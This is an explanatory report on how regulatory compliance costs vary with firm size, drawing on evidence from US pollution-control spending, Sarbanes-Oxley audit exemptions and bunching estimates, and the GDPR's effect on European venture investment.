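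Researchers also need to know which firms each rule covers. Chambers and colleagues note that there is no way to search the federal code for every small-business exemption. A record of which rules apply at each firm size could build on existing data. *Regulatory Intensity and Firm-Specific Exposure* (Kalmenovitz, 2023) measures individual firms' exposure to regulation using forms on which agencies estimate how many responses a rule will require and how many hours those responses will take. These are regulators' forecasts, not records of what any particular workplace spends. But if researchers added the minimum firm size at which each rule applies, they could separate the rules small firms must follow from those they are exempt from, and estimate what an exempt firm would pay if it lost its exemption.

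## Environmental rules and permits

Environmental regulation has the longest record of what businesses of different sizes spend on compliance. The US Census Bureau asked factories about pollution control in its Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures survey, which covered most years between 1973 and 1994, and then 1999 and 2005. Using this survey, Becker and colleagues found that spending per dollar of output rises with factory size. Economists who instead counted how many small factories opened or survived mostly concluded that environmental rules hurt those factories.

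### What existing factories spend

Becker and colleagues matched the survey answers to the Bureau's manufacturing censuses and annual surveys, which record each plant's employment, industry and output. This gave them 321,526 observations, each covering one plant in one year. They divided the yearly cost of running a plant's pollution controls, including wages, materials, fuel, contractors and depreciation, by the value of the goods it shipped. They then compared plants in six size bands, holding industry, state and year constant.

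About 22% of the plants reported spending nothing. Some produce no pollution. Others may have left the question blank or may pollute without regulators noticing. Becker and colleagues couldn't tell these cases apart, so they fitted two models and treated the results as outer bounds. The two-part model takes every zero as true. It estimates the chance that a plant spends anything and how much the spenders spend, then combines the two. The Heckman selection model assumes that every plant that reported zero actually had costs.

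The table shows how much more plants in each size band spend per $1,000 of output than plants with fewer than 50 employees. It leaves out 628 observations with implausibly high spending.

| Employees | Two-part model | Heckman model |
|---|---|---|
| 50–99 | −$0.05 | +$0.48 |
| 100–249 | +$0.35 | +$1.33 |
| 250–499 | +$0.79 | +$2.44 |
| 500–999 | +$1.26 | +$3.60 |
| 1,000 or more | +$1.93 | +$5.49 |

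For a plant in the top band that ships $200 million of goods a year, the gap is between about $390,000 and $1.1 million. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because a Heckman model works best with a variable that affects whether a plant spends but not how much, and Becker and colleagues had none. The gap shrinks to $1.34 and $4.41 when they control for a plant's age and whether its owner has other plants. With those controls, spending per dollar in the two-part model exceeds the smallest plants' level only at plants with about 250 or more employees.

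The result holds for air, water and solid waste separately, and for costs per employee instead of per unit of output. It also seems to hold for firms. A plant that belongs to a larger company spends more than a stand-alone plant of the same size, perhaps because the company has more reputation and assets to lose. Older published averages for 1976–1978 peak at plants with 500 to 999 employees, close to the peak in the economy-wide wage data.

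An earlier edition of Crain and Crain's study estimated that environmental costs per employee were almost five times higher at small firms than at large ones. The economist Winston Harrington, whom Becker and colleagues quote, called the underlying claim of economies of scale "utterly without foundation". He objected that the researchers had relied on a regression coefficient for employment and ignored the one for sales, which implied the opposite.

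From the late 1970s on, however, the Census Bureau left plants with fewer than 20 employees out of the survey in every year but 1999. Such plants were about two thirds of all American factories in 1977. The band of "fewer than 50 employees" therefore mostly means 20 to 49, and the data contain little about smaller plants.

### Why small plants spend less

Fixed costs show up among plants that report some spending. In the two-part model, the smallest of these plants have the highest cost per dollar of output. Plants with 100 to 249 employees spend about 27% less per dollar than the smallest, and plants with 1,000 or more spend about 13% less. But only 49% of the smallest plants spend anything, compared with 95% of the largest. Averaged over all plants, the largest therefore spend about 1.7 times as much per dollar of output as the smallest (0.95 × 0.87 ≈ 0.83, compared with 0.49).

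American air rules spare small plants through both exemptions and weak enforcement. The federal government classifies every county each year by whether its air meets national standards. Becker and Henderson (2001), in *Costs of Air Quality Regulation*, explain how a plant's duties depend on its county, its age and how much it could emit:

| Plant | County meets the standard | County misses the standard |
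|---|---|---|
| New, large | Best available equipment, negotiated with an eye to cost | Cleanest equipment in existence, whatever the cost |
| New, small | No equipment rule | Same rule, but regulators often reach small plants late or never |
| Existing | No equipment rule until a major expansion | Reasonable retrofits, with small plants often left alone |

In the cleaner counties, a plant originally counted as large if it could emit 100 tons a year of any one of the main pollutants, even if it actually emitted less. A similar threshold determines which plants are "major sources" that need an operating permit under Title V of the Clean Air Act, with lower tonnages for toxic pollutants and for the smoggiest areas. A tonnage threshold tracks harm more closely than a headcount would. A small furniture workshop that uses a lot of solvent can exceed it while a much larger assembly plant stays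 below.

Operators can also choose to stay below the major-source threshold. *EPA Oversight of Synthetic Minor Source Permitting*, by the law firm Mitchell Williams, describes a "synthetic minor source" as one that could emit enough to count as major but accepts permit limits that keep it below the threshold. Suppose a plant's equipment would emit 130 tons if it ran every hour of the year. If the operator agrees to run it for no more than 6,400 hours, its potential emissions fall to 95 tons and it avoids the duties of a major source. This is a form of bunching that the regulator approves. The limit may reduce the plant's output a lot, or not at all if the plant would not have run at night anyway.

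Mitchell Williams' *Identification of SM-80 Facilities* explains that regulators use the label SM-80 for a synthetic minor source at 80% or more of the major-source threshold. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Office of Inspector General (2024) concluded that the EPA had not ensured that two of the largest air agencies identified and inspected these facilities.

Inspectors generally concentrate on big plants. Becker and Henderson (1997) interviewed officials and plant managers in Rhode Island for *Effects of Air Quality Regulation on Decisions of Firms in Polluting Industries* and reported that small plants were inspected once or twice a decade, or never. Between 1985 and 1992, inspectors visited about 20% of organic chemical plants and 27% of metal container plants at least once, but only 6.8% of wood furniture plants and 2.4% of plastics plants, two industries made up mostly of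 small producers. Weak enforcement explained little of small firms' light burden in the economy-wide wage data, but it probably explains more here, because in counties with dirty air the law covers small new plants that regulators often don't inspect.

### Whether small plants open and survive

Surveys miss factories that closed or were never built. Pashigian (1984), in *The Effect of Environmental Regulation on Optimal Plant Size and Factor Shares*, instead examined how industries changed after the Clean Air Act of 1970 and the water pollution law of 1972. He found that industries with high pollution control costs ended up with fewer and larger plants.

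*How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation*, a magazine version of the work, reports that the number of plants in the 20 industries with the highest control costs fell by 5.9% between 1972 and 1977, although output grew faster there than in the average industry. Small plants' share of the market in those industries rose from 25% in 1958 to 30.2% in 1972, then fell back to 25% by 1977. After allowing for energy prices, market growth and workplace safety rules, Pashigian estimated that the share would have reached about 32% without environmental regulation.

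Costs by plant size and the timing of the rules both count against his reading. Evans (1986), in *The Differential Effect of Regulation Across Plant Size*, criticised him for using industry averages and obtained Census figures on control costs for three sizes of plant. Cost per employee rose with plant size in 375 of 403 industries, and the rise was statistically significant in 214. Becker and Henderson report that before Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, usually only the very largest plants faced any air regulation. Air rules therefore seem unlikely to explain why small plants lost a fifth of their expected market share, though water rules or stricter standards for new plants might account for some of the loss.

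*Environmental Regulation as a Barrier to the Formation of Small Manufacturing Establishments* (Dean, Brown and Stango, 2000) found that, across 170 industries over ten years, heavier environmental regulation was associated with fewer openings of small plants (under 100 employees) and had no detectable effect on openings of large ones. An earlier study for the Small Business Administration, *Pollution Regulation as a Barrier to the Formation of Small Manufacturing Establishments* (Dean, 1994), suggests how this might happen. In 1977, the whole effect came from an increase in the smallest size at which a plant could produce efficiently, but by 1982 and 1987 that increase accounted for only part of it. Dean interpreted the rest as the result of more complicated administration and the growing difficulty of finding sites and getting permits, but he did not measure these factors.

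*Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries* (Becker and Henderson, 2000) compares plant openings in four polluting industries from 1963 to 1992 in counties that missed the ozone standard and counties that met it, before and after the rules took effect. It estimates that missing the standard cut openings by 26–45%. The drop came first among plants owned by multi-plant companies, which are typically about ten times as large as single-plant firms of the same age. Small independent plants were affected later, and production in some industries shifted towards them. In metal containers, multi-plant companies opened 106 plants between 1967 and 1972 but only 45 between 1987 and 1992, while single-plant firms opened 71 and 72 in the same periods.

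The shift doesn't mean that small entrants did well. Independent openings in organic chemicals rose from 111 in 1967–1972 to 176 in 1977–1982, many of them in counties where the industry had never operated, and few of those plants lasted. Becker and Henderson admit that the evidence for a national shift towards independents rests on changes over time that could have other causes. Their comparison between counties is much firmer.

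## Financial reporting rules and the firms they exempt

Financial reporting data can show what happens to a company's costs when it loses an exemption, which pollution surveys can't. American listed companies publish their audit fees, and every year some grow past the clear size threshold for exemption from one costly rule, so economists can see how their fees change.

### What section 404 requires

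Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the managers of every listed company to assess its internal controls once a year and publish their conclusion. One such control might stop the employee who approves a payment from also recording it. Section 404(b) requires the audit that Jackson and AFREF defend, in which the outside auditor checks whether the controls work in practice, including controls that an ordinary audit of the accounts would skip.

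Only the outside audit has exemptions, so a small company still pays for its managers' assessment. The exemption depends mainly on public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. Companies with a float of $75 million or more have needed the audit since 2004. The SEC kept postponing it for smaller companies until Congress exempted them permanently in 2010. The JOBS Act of 2012 exempts most newly listed companies for up to five years. In 2020 the SEC also exempted companies with little revenue, such as biotechnology firms still developing their first drug.

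The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal policy for Congress, summarised the position as of June 2025 in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025):

| Company | Outside audit of controls |
|---|---|
| Float below $75 million | Exempt |
| Float of $75–700 million, revenue below $100 million | Exempt |
| Float of $75–700 million, revenue of $100 million or more | Required |
| Float of $700 million or more | Required |
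| Newly listed, revenue below $1.235 billion | Exempt for up to five years, unless the float reaches $700 million |

### What companies pay when they lose the exemption

In an earlier report, also called *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2006), GAO found that the smallest companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with $0.13 at the largest. Those fees cover the whole audit, and small companies had paid proportionally more for audits long before the act. Most small companies had also not yet started complying with section 404 because of the postponements. The ratio of almost nine to one is good evidence that audits have a large fixed cost, but weaker evidence about section 404. However, GAO found that the gap grew in 2004, particularly for companies that had implemented the section.

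Auditors rarely bill separately for testing controls. For its 2025 report, GAO therefore tracked total audit fees at 98 companies that lost the exemption between 2019 and 2023. The median increase was $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost the exemption. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies pay their auditor to examine the controls in advance. They rose by another $47,000 the year after.

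Companies that lose the exemption are usually growing, and larger companies pay more for audits anyway. When GAO controlled for revenue in a sample of 96 companies, those without the exemption paid 19% more for audits than those with it. GAO warns that this sample does not represent all listed companies. Revenue is an imperfect control, since a growing company may add subsidiaries or foreign offices that make its accounts harder to audit.

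Other researchers get figures of the same order of magnitude. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to exempt more companies, includes several. In 2019, the SEC estimated $210,000 a year. Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon estimated an 8.8% increase in audit fees, or about $100,000 a year. Ge, Koester and McVay estimated $73,165 a year for companies with a market value below $300 million.

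In a 2013 survey that GAO cites, audit fees made up almost half of what companies spent on section 404. In 2023, the consultancy Protiviti surveyed companies about the rest of this spending, which is mostly on staff and software. Companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million, and those with more than $10 billion spent an average of about $1.8 million. On those averages, a company with $1 billion in revenue spends about 0.1% of it on internal compliance work, and one with $20 billion spends less than 0.01%.

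Compliance costs depend on a company's complexity as well as its size. In the Protiviti survey, companies with a single location averaged $700,000, and those with ten or more averaged $1.6 million. A small company with offices in a dozen countries may have costs closer to those of a much larger one.

One exempt biotechnology company expected a bigger increase than GAO measured. Its representative told GAO that losing the exemption would raise its audit fees from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 of internal costs. The company may be unusual, and it had an interest in keeping its exemption.

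Share prices provide evidence that doesn't depend on companies' own records. When the SEC announced postponements of the audit, some companies received longer delays than others because their financial years ended on different dates. The economist Ivy Zhang compared investors' reactions and found that small companies with the longer delay gained 1.3% in value relative to those with the shorter one. That was about $290,000 for the median small company, which was worth $22 million. Among larger companies, with a median value of $509 million, she found no significant difference. Investors seem to have thought the audit mattered much more to tiny companies than to mid-sized ones.

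It is unclear whether the audit has become cheaper, as its defenders argue. In 2007 the audit regulator replaced its original standard with one that requires less work. Protiviti's surveys show flat internal costs from 2016 to 2023, and GAO found no significant change in audit fees from 2019 to 2023. But the auditors and company directors GAO interviewed said costs were rising because inspectors now demanded more documentation. One director said testing took 3,000 hours in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024. The regulator's officials replied that neither the standard nor their approach to inspections had changed.

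### How bunching becomes a cost estimate

Audit fees miss costs that companies never record, such as managers' lost time or the advantage a competitor gains from reading a company's disclosures. Bunching can capture these costs. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, used bunching at three public-float thresholds to estimate the cost of the rules that take effect there.

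Ewens and colleagues begin with how companies avoid a threshold. Companies just below one had more debt than similar companies just above it, and they paid out more in dividends and share buybacks. In effect, they were returning money to shareholders and borrowing to replace it, which shrinks the float without shrinking the business. They were also more likely to release bad news in the second quarter of the financial year, when the SEC measures float, but not in the third. Ewens and colleagues found no change in investment.

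The next step is to find the marginal company, the largest one that still thinks avoidance is worthwhile. Suppose that, without the rule, ten companies would have a float in each $1 million step above $75 million. If 200 companies have moved below the line, then companies with a natural float of up to $95 million must be avoiding it. In practice share prices move around and companies miss their target, so there is no neat spike at $74.9 million. Ewens and colleagues instead drew two cumulative curves, showing the share of companies below each level of float with and without the rule, and estimated the range from the area between them:

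range = √(2A / f)

Here A is the area and f is the share of companies that would normally fall in each $1 million step near the threshold. They adjusted the result for companies that can't easily change their float. They based the curve without the rule on years when the threshold did not exist.

The last step puts a price on avoidance. Too much debt makes a company less valuable, and the damage grows with the square of the distortion. If a company would naturally have a float of z and squeezes it down to the threshold T, the yearly cost is roughly

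k = K·z·(1 − T/z)²

where K depends on the company's valuation, its interest rate and an earlier estimate of how quickly extra debt becomes expensive. The marginal company is indifferent between paying this cost and obeying the rule, so k is also the cost of the rule.

An earlier draft of the study, *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2022), gives the dollar amounts:

| Float threshold | What starts above it | Natural float of the marginal company | Yearly cost of the rules to it |
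|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million, 1994–2007 | Fuller disclosure | $27 million | $26,000 |
| $75 million, 2003–2007 | Section 404 and faster filing | $95 million | $122,000 |
| $700 million, 2012–2018, newly listed companies only | Outside audit of controls, fuller disclosure and other duties | $838 million | $713,000 |

The cost estimate depends heavily on the marginal company's natural float. The $122,000 in the second row implies that K is about 0.03. If the marginal company had a natural float of $85 million instead of $95 million, the same formula would give about $36,000.

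These are net costs, so if fuller disclosure makes it cheaper for a company to raise money, that benefit is already subtracted. This is probably one reason the estimate for section 404 is far below what companies say they spend. In an SEC survey, companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million reported a median cost of $510,000, about four times the estimate. Exaggeration by the companies may also explain some of the gap. The estimate excludes benefits to anyone outside the company, such as investors who avoid a fraud elsewhere because audits are more common.

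### From companies near the line to the median company

In the published version, each of the three sets of rules costs companies near its threshold between 1.2% and 1.8% of their market value. For the median listed company, the total is 4.3%. This is the present value of all future compliance costs, equivalent to about 0.3% of market value a year at the 7% discount rate that the draft used.

To extend their cost estimates from companies near a threshold to the median company, Ewens and colleagues needed to know how the cost changes with size. They estimated from audit fees and survey answers that it grows with public float raised to a power between 0.41 and 0.46. This power, the exponent b in C = A·s^b, is close to the 0.50 that Slemrod and Venkatesh found for income-tax compliance. At 0.46, a company with ten times the float pays about 2.9 times as much, so its cost as a share of float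 is less than a third as large.

The median company's total depends heavily on this scaling step. In the draft, the median float was $102 million and the total was 4.1%, based on the $700 million threshold alone. Scaling $713,000 down from a float of $838 million gives about $293,000 a year, which is worth $4.2 million at a 7% discount rate. The estimate for a median company therefore comes from newly listed companies about eight times its size. Some of the relief those companies were trying to keep, such as permission to sound out investors before a share sale, matters mainly to companies that have just listed. The published study's range of 2.1% to 6.3%, which reflects different assumptions about scaling, is a better guide than the single figure.

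The draft also compares costs with profits before interest, tax and depreciation. In the mid-1990s, companies with a float of $10 million spent about 10.5% of these profits on compliance, while those with a float of around $1 billion spent 0.13%. After 2002, the burden jumped for companies with floats between $75 million and $700 million, which were too big to be exempt but not big enough to absorb the cost easily. Trebbi and colleagues found a similar peak among mid-sized firms in their wage data.

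### Why some economists doubt the estimates

Dharmapala found a modest excess of companies below the $75 million threshold between 2003 and 2009, but almost no bunching there after 2010. He argues that researchers can't infer what a rule costs from the size of the excess, because nobody observes what companies pay to manage their float. A small excess might mean that complying is cheap or that avoiding the rule is expensive.

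Ewens and colleagues fill this gap with other economists' estimates of the damage from too much debt, and they get similar results with a different model of that damage. But both models cover only the cost of the extra debt. A company that also talks down its own share price bears a further cost, and if that cost is large, the rule costs more than they estimate.

The two studies also differ on the later years. When Ewens and colleagues repeated their analysis of the $75 million threshold for 2008 to 2018, they found a yearly cost of $156,000, higher than before. Part of the difference is that, from 2008, companies above the line also lost access to lighter disclosure rules, which gave companies more reason to stay below it. The period also includes 2008 and 2009, when Dharmapala still found bunching. Dharmapala's result is consistent with the audit becoming less burdensome after the 2007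 standard, but companies might also have stopped avoiding the line because their debts were already high after the financial crisis.

Bunching can also distort simple comparisons of companies just above and just below $75 million, because companies that deliberately moved below differ from those that did not. Peter Iliev (2010) used a version of this comparison that allows for companies ending up on the unexpected side of the line, and found that section 404 raised audit fees by 98%, or about $132,000 for a company near the threshold. This is close to the $122,000 from the bunching estimate. He also found lower share returns at small companies that had to comply. His figures come from the first years of the rule, before the lighter standard, so they probably overstate what a company would pay now.

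Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) studied what companies near the exemption threshold did to stay exempt. They found that some paid out more cash and published more bad news, which Ewens and colleagues also found later, but that some also invested less. If they are right about investment, the exemption holds back real growth, whereas if Ewens and colleagues are right, it mostly changes how companies finance themselves, which is a much smaller loss to the economy.

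### Whether the rules explain the fall in listed companies

The number of listed American companies has fallen from more than 8,000 in the 1990s to about 4,000. Business groups often blame regulation. Ewens and colleagues tested this explanation on 21,066 venture-backed companies, 1,957 of which went public between 1992 and 2018. They estimated how the chance of listing falls as the expected cost of the rules rises, then recalculated that chance with lower costs.

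After 2000, a company in the sample had a 0.95% chance of listing in any year, down about six percentage points. Removing the Sarbanes-Oxley costs would have raised it only to 0.96%, because 82% of these companies would have been small enough to be exempt when they listed. Removing the costs of all the rules studied would have raised it to 1.4%, so these rules account for about 7% of the fall. In an article from Columbia Business School, Ewens gives more weight to private funding, which lets companies raise large sums without listing.

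The rules made no measurable difference to whether listed companies went private, perhaps because much of the cost comes at the start and a company can't recover it by going private. In 2006, GAO suspected some effect because the number of companies leaving the stock market rose from 143 in 2001 to 245 in 2004. But the companies that left were very small and made up only 2% of listed companies.

The 7% figure leaves out the effect of rules that apply to every listed company, because Ewens and colleagues studied only rules with a size threshold. It also covers only companies with venture capital backing, which account for about half of new listings. Even so, the figure would need to be several times larger for regulation to be the main cause.

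### What investors lose

An outside audit helps investors only if auditors find problems that managers would miss or hide. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. They compared this with two estimated losses from undetected control failures: $719 million in lost earnings at companies that failed to fix weak controls, and a $935 million fall in market value that was delayed because investors didn't know about the problems.

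Lost earnings make shareholders as a group poorer, while a delayed fall in share prices mostly moves money from people who buy before the fall to people who sell to them. The lost earnings alone still exceed the savings, but companies with weak controls often have other problems that an audit might not have fixed.

The difference is smaller for restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. From 2021 to 2023, 5.4% of small exempt companies a year had to correct a material error, against 4.8% of the mid-sized companies that needed the audit and 1.6% of the largest. The rate was 14.7% among newly listed companies with the temporary exemption, though an accounting problem specific to shell companies inflated the 2021 figure, and the rate in 2023 was 7.9%. Either the exemption or the companies' youth could explain these errors.

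The effect may be larger than the small gap between exempt and mid-sized companies suggests. The exempt group includes many companies with little or no revenue, which rarely need to correct their accounts because those accounts contain little that could be wrong.

The closest thing to an experiment came in 2020, when the SEC exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue from the audit of internal controls. A 2024 working paper by McCallen, Schmardebeck, Shipman and Whited, as described by the SEC, compared the newly exempt companies with those that still needed the audit. Most of the exempt companies dropped it, and the paper found no significant difference afterwards in how often managers reported weak controls or in the quality of the accounts. This is the strongest evidence that exemptions can be harmless, because it covers the modern audit rather than the expensive early version.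 But low-revenue companies tend to have simple accounts, and controls that auditors have recently tested may take years to deteriorate.

Auditors also miss many weak controls. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that had to correct their accounts. Auditors had given only 34% of them a negative opinion on their controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which the auditor revised after the problem became public.

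The benefits can still be large for some companies. Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues found that when companies that had reported weak controls later received a clean opinion from their auditor, the return investors demanded fell by 1.51 percentage points. For a company with shares worth $75 million, that saves about $1.1 million a year, roughly five times the increase in audit fees that GAO measured. Investors may have been rewarding the repair itself, in which case a company whose controls were always sound would gain less.

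If most exempt companies stood to gain this much, they would buy the audit voluntarily, but fewer than 6% did in 2024. The SEC infers that most companies expect the cost to exceed the benefit, though it notes that some of the benefit goes to others, including investors who trust the whole market more. Managers may also decline the audit because they don't want their work checked.

### Moving the thresholds

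The European Union sets reporting duties by size too. Private companies must publish fuller accounts as their turnover, assets and workforce grow, and Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya (2018) found that some manage their size to stay below the thresholds. The EU has also raised the threshold for sustainability reports on matters such as emissions and working conditions. The original rules would have covered many companies with 250 employees. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to limit the requirement to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover.

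The SEC's proposal of May 2026, which AFREF opposes, would change far more for American listed companies. It would replace most of the present categories with two. Only companies listed for at least five years, with a float of at least $2 billion for two years running, would need the outside audit. That would exempt 1,596 more companies, about 60% of those that now need it. Exempt companies could also publish less about executive pay and provide two years of audited results instead of three. A separate SEC proposal would let any listed company report twice a year instead of quarterly.

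The SEC expects all this to save companies about $1.9 billion a year. Most of that comes from a forecast that each newly exempt company would save about $859,000 on its annual report, including 897 hours of staff time at $616 an hour. Audit fees are a much smaller part. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that accounting firms stand to lose more than $400 million. That is about $250,000 for each of the 1,596 companies, close to GAO's $219,000.

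A $250,000 audit equals 0.33% of the public float of a company at the old $75 million threshold, 0.04% at $700 million, and about 0.01% at $2 billion. Larger companies pay more for audits, but even a $1 million audit would equal only 0.05% of a $2 billion float. The SEC acknowledges that the relative burden could be lighter for the companies it now wants to exempt. Its better argument is that their investors need the audit less, because more analysts and large shareholders watch these companies. The SEC also says the companies still covered would account for 93.5% of the market's total float.

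Georgiev (2026), a law professor who supports simpler categories, objects to that last figure in a letter to the SEC. He argues that disclosure law protects the investors in each company, so the share of the market that remains covered is the wrong measure. His sharpest criticism concerns the five-year rule. GE Vernova, an energy company that General Electric split off, has a float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees. It already pays for the outside audit, but under the proposal it could stop because it has been listed under its own name for less than five years.

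## GDPR and venture investment

Disclosure rules explain little of the fall in American listings, but a company considering a listing has usually been raising money for years. A fixed cost should matter more to a start-up still looking for its first investors. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers such start-ups, and a group of economists has studied whether it reduced their venture capital, the money specialist investors put into young companies in return for shares. They found that the number of deals fell by about a quarter relative to the United States in the first year. It is much less clear how much of that fall compliance cost explains.

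### What the law requires and whom it spares

The EU adopted the GDPR on 14 April 2016 and has applied it since 25 May 2018. A firm needs a legal basis, such as informed consent, to process personal data. It must collect no more data than it needs, keep the data secure and report serious breaches quickly. If customers ask to see, correct or erase their data, the firm generally has a month to respond. Some firms must also appoint a data protection officer. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so a start-up with €1 million in revenue could in theory be fined 20 times that amount.

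Very few of the GDPR's requirements depend on a firm's size. The main exemption is that organisations with fewer than 250 employees don't have to keep a register of how they process data. They lose it if they process personal data more than occasionally, as almost any start-up with an app does. Fixed costs should therefore be easier to see here than under American pollution or audit rules, where exemptions hide them.

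In 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the relief to organisations with fewer than 750 employees unless their processing is high-risk, according to the legislative tracker BILL. The Commission argued that the jump in duties at 250 employees is a "cliff-edge" that discourages growth. Nearly 38,000 companies would become newly eligible, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law. The European Parliament wanted a limit of 1,000 employees. The Brussels Times' *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms* reports that in June 2026 negotiators agreed to define the new category as companies with fewer than 1,000 employees and either up to €200 million in turnover or up to €172 million in assets. The member states' representatives confirmed the text on 26 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026). Under the new rule, a ten-person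 start-up would have less record-keeping to do but would still have to answer requests and secure its data.

A separate package, the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR more broadly. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must now negotiate with the Parliament. They want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

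### How far European deals fell

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, counted venture deals (individual funding rounds) in Crunchbase and VentureXpert from January 2014 to April 2019. They used difference-in-differences, with American ventures as the unaffected comparison group. After May 2018, European ventures closed 26.1% fewer deals a month than the American trend would predict, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher. Because this estimate is relative to American deals, the number of European deals need not have fallen by 26.1%.

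The fall in deals was larger for ventures that rely heavily on data (31%), ventures up to three years old (30.3%) and early-stage deals (34%). Ventures that sell to consumers lost more deals than those that sell to businesses. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) report in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* that first funding rounds fell by 17.8%. That is less than the fall in deals overall, which is surprising if fixed costs hit newcomers hardest, although the two figures may come from different samples.

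The economists published a first version in November 2018, only six months after the law took effect. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, had about four months of data from after the rollout:

| | Working paper, 2018 | Published study, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2017–September 2018 | January 2014–April 2019 |
| Database | Crunchbase | Crunchbase and VentureXpert |
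| Number of deals | −17.6% | −26.1% |
| Deals by ventures up to three years old | −19.0% | −30.3% |

The published paper estimates a larger fall in the number of deals than the working paper did, but headlines from 2018 reported a much larger fall in the amount invested. ITIF (2018) announced that venture capital for EU technology firms had fallen by more than 50%. It seems to have combined two estimates from the working paper, a fall of about 18% in the number of deals and one of about 40% in the average deal size. Together these imply a fall of about 51% in total investment (1 − 0.82 × 0.60 = 0.51).

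The multiplication doesn't work because Jia and colleagues estimated deal size in logarithms, which describes a typical deal and gives the few huge ones little weight. If investors make nine deals of $1 million and one of $50 million, and the nine small deals then halve in size, the average fall measured in logarithms is about 46%. Total investment falls by only 8%, from $59 million to $54.5 million. Deals in the sample were even more uneven. The average European deal was about $22 million, some 15 times the median of $1.42 million, compared with about 6 times in the example.

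Jia and colleagues found a 26.5% fall when they estimated total dollars directly. Even that figure is uncertain. In another version of the estimate, the loss was $13.9 million a week per country in each of two broad industry groups, but it shrank to $3.4 million when they capped the largest weekly totals. The estimated fall in the number of deals also shrank, from 17.6% to 9.1%, under a different statistical model.

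ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) reports a 26% fall in investment. The figure matches Jia and colleagues' published estimate of 26.1%, but that estimate is for the number of deals, and their data end in April 2019.

### American investors in European start-ups

European start-ups depend on American investors because venture capital is scarcer in Europe. Annual venture investment has averaged about 0.2% of GDP in the EU over the past decade, compared with 0.7% in the US. A second study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, latest version 2025), examines whether the GDPR drove some of these investors away.

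The study used a triple difference, which adds a comparison between industries that rely heavily on data and industries that don't. Suppose the number of European rounds with American investors falls by 30% in data-heavy industries and by 10% in the others, while in the US both kinds of industry change by the same percentage. The 10% fall is then treated as a general European problem, such as a weak economy, and only the extra fall is attributed to the GDPR. Here that is about 22%, since 0.70 divided by 0.90 is 0.78.

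Jin and colleagues found that funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in the exposed European industries, relative to the rest. Established American investors were also less likely to invest alone or to lead a syndicate, a group of investors that funds a round. The lead investor normally puts in the most money and does most of the checking. In the rounds that went ahead, lead investors were closer to the venture than before.

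A version from June 2025, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), has a slightly different team and an ordinary difference-in-differences design, and puts more emphasis on the lost money. It estimates that the amount invested in European rounds with an American participant fell by about 10%, or $1.6 billion a year. It also gives more detail about which deals disappeared. The percentages below follow from its published coefficients:

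| European ventures | Rounds led by US investors | Rounds led by European investors |
|---|---|---|
| All | −20.6% | −13.0% |
| Data-related | −24.8% | −14.0% |
| Other | −14.5% | −9.3% |
| Never funded before | −23.4% | −14.1% |
| Follow-on deals | −16.1% | −9.3% |

The estimates for American-led rounds use European-led rounds in American ventures as the comparison group, and these involve different investors. A change in European funds' interest in American start-ups would therefore shift the estimates even if American investors had not changed their behavior.

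The distance between a venture and its lead investor fell by about 14%. Americans also joined more rounds led by European investors, which made up for part of the withdrawal. Jia and colleagues report that the chance of an American and a European investor sharing a deal rose by 37 percentage points, but this can't follow from their own estimate. In a probit model like theirs, a coefficient of 0.206 can change a probability by at most 8 points. The abstract of the latest version doesn't mention the 37-point figure.

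### Whether the United States is a fair comparison

Difference-in-differences works only if the GDPR did not affect the comparison group. Investors who leave Europe may put the same money into American start-ups, in which case the estimate counts each moved deal twice, as a loss in Europe and a gain in the US. If Europe has 100 deals and the US has 200, roughly the proportions in these databases, and 10 deals move from Europe to the US, Europe then has 90% of its old total and the US has 105%. The estimated fall is 14%, although Europe lost only 10% and the combined total did not change.

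Investors probably did divert some money from Europe to the United States. In an April draft of the June paper, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) show that deals by American investors rose at home while they fell in Europe. The 2018 working paper warned that diversion would make its estimates too high. The estimated fall was similar when the comparison was with the rest of the world, mainly Australia, Canada, China, Israel, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea, so an American boom is less likely to explain the whole effect. But investors could have moved money to those countries as well.

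The GDPR also covers American firms that serve people in the EU, so some ventures in the comparison group had to comply. If the law reduced investment in those ventures, the estimates of lost investment are too low.

Firms and investors also knew the text of the law two years before it applied. Deals for consumer-facing ventures had already fallen significantly between April 2016 and May 2018, according to INFORMS, while deals for business-facing ventures fell only afterwards. The working paper's data begin in July 2017, so any earlier decline would have lowered its baseline and led it to understate the effect. Investors might also have rushed to close deals before May 2018, which would exaggerate the drop that followed. The published study's longer period reduces both problems.

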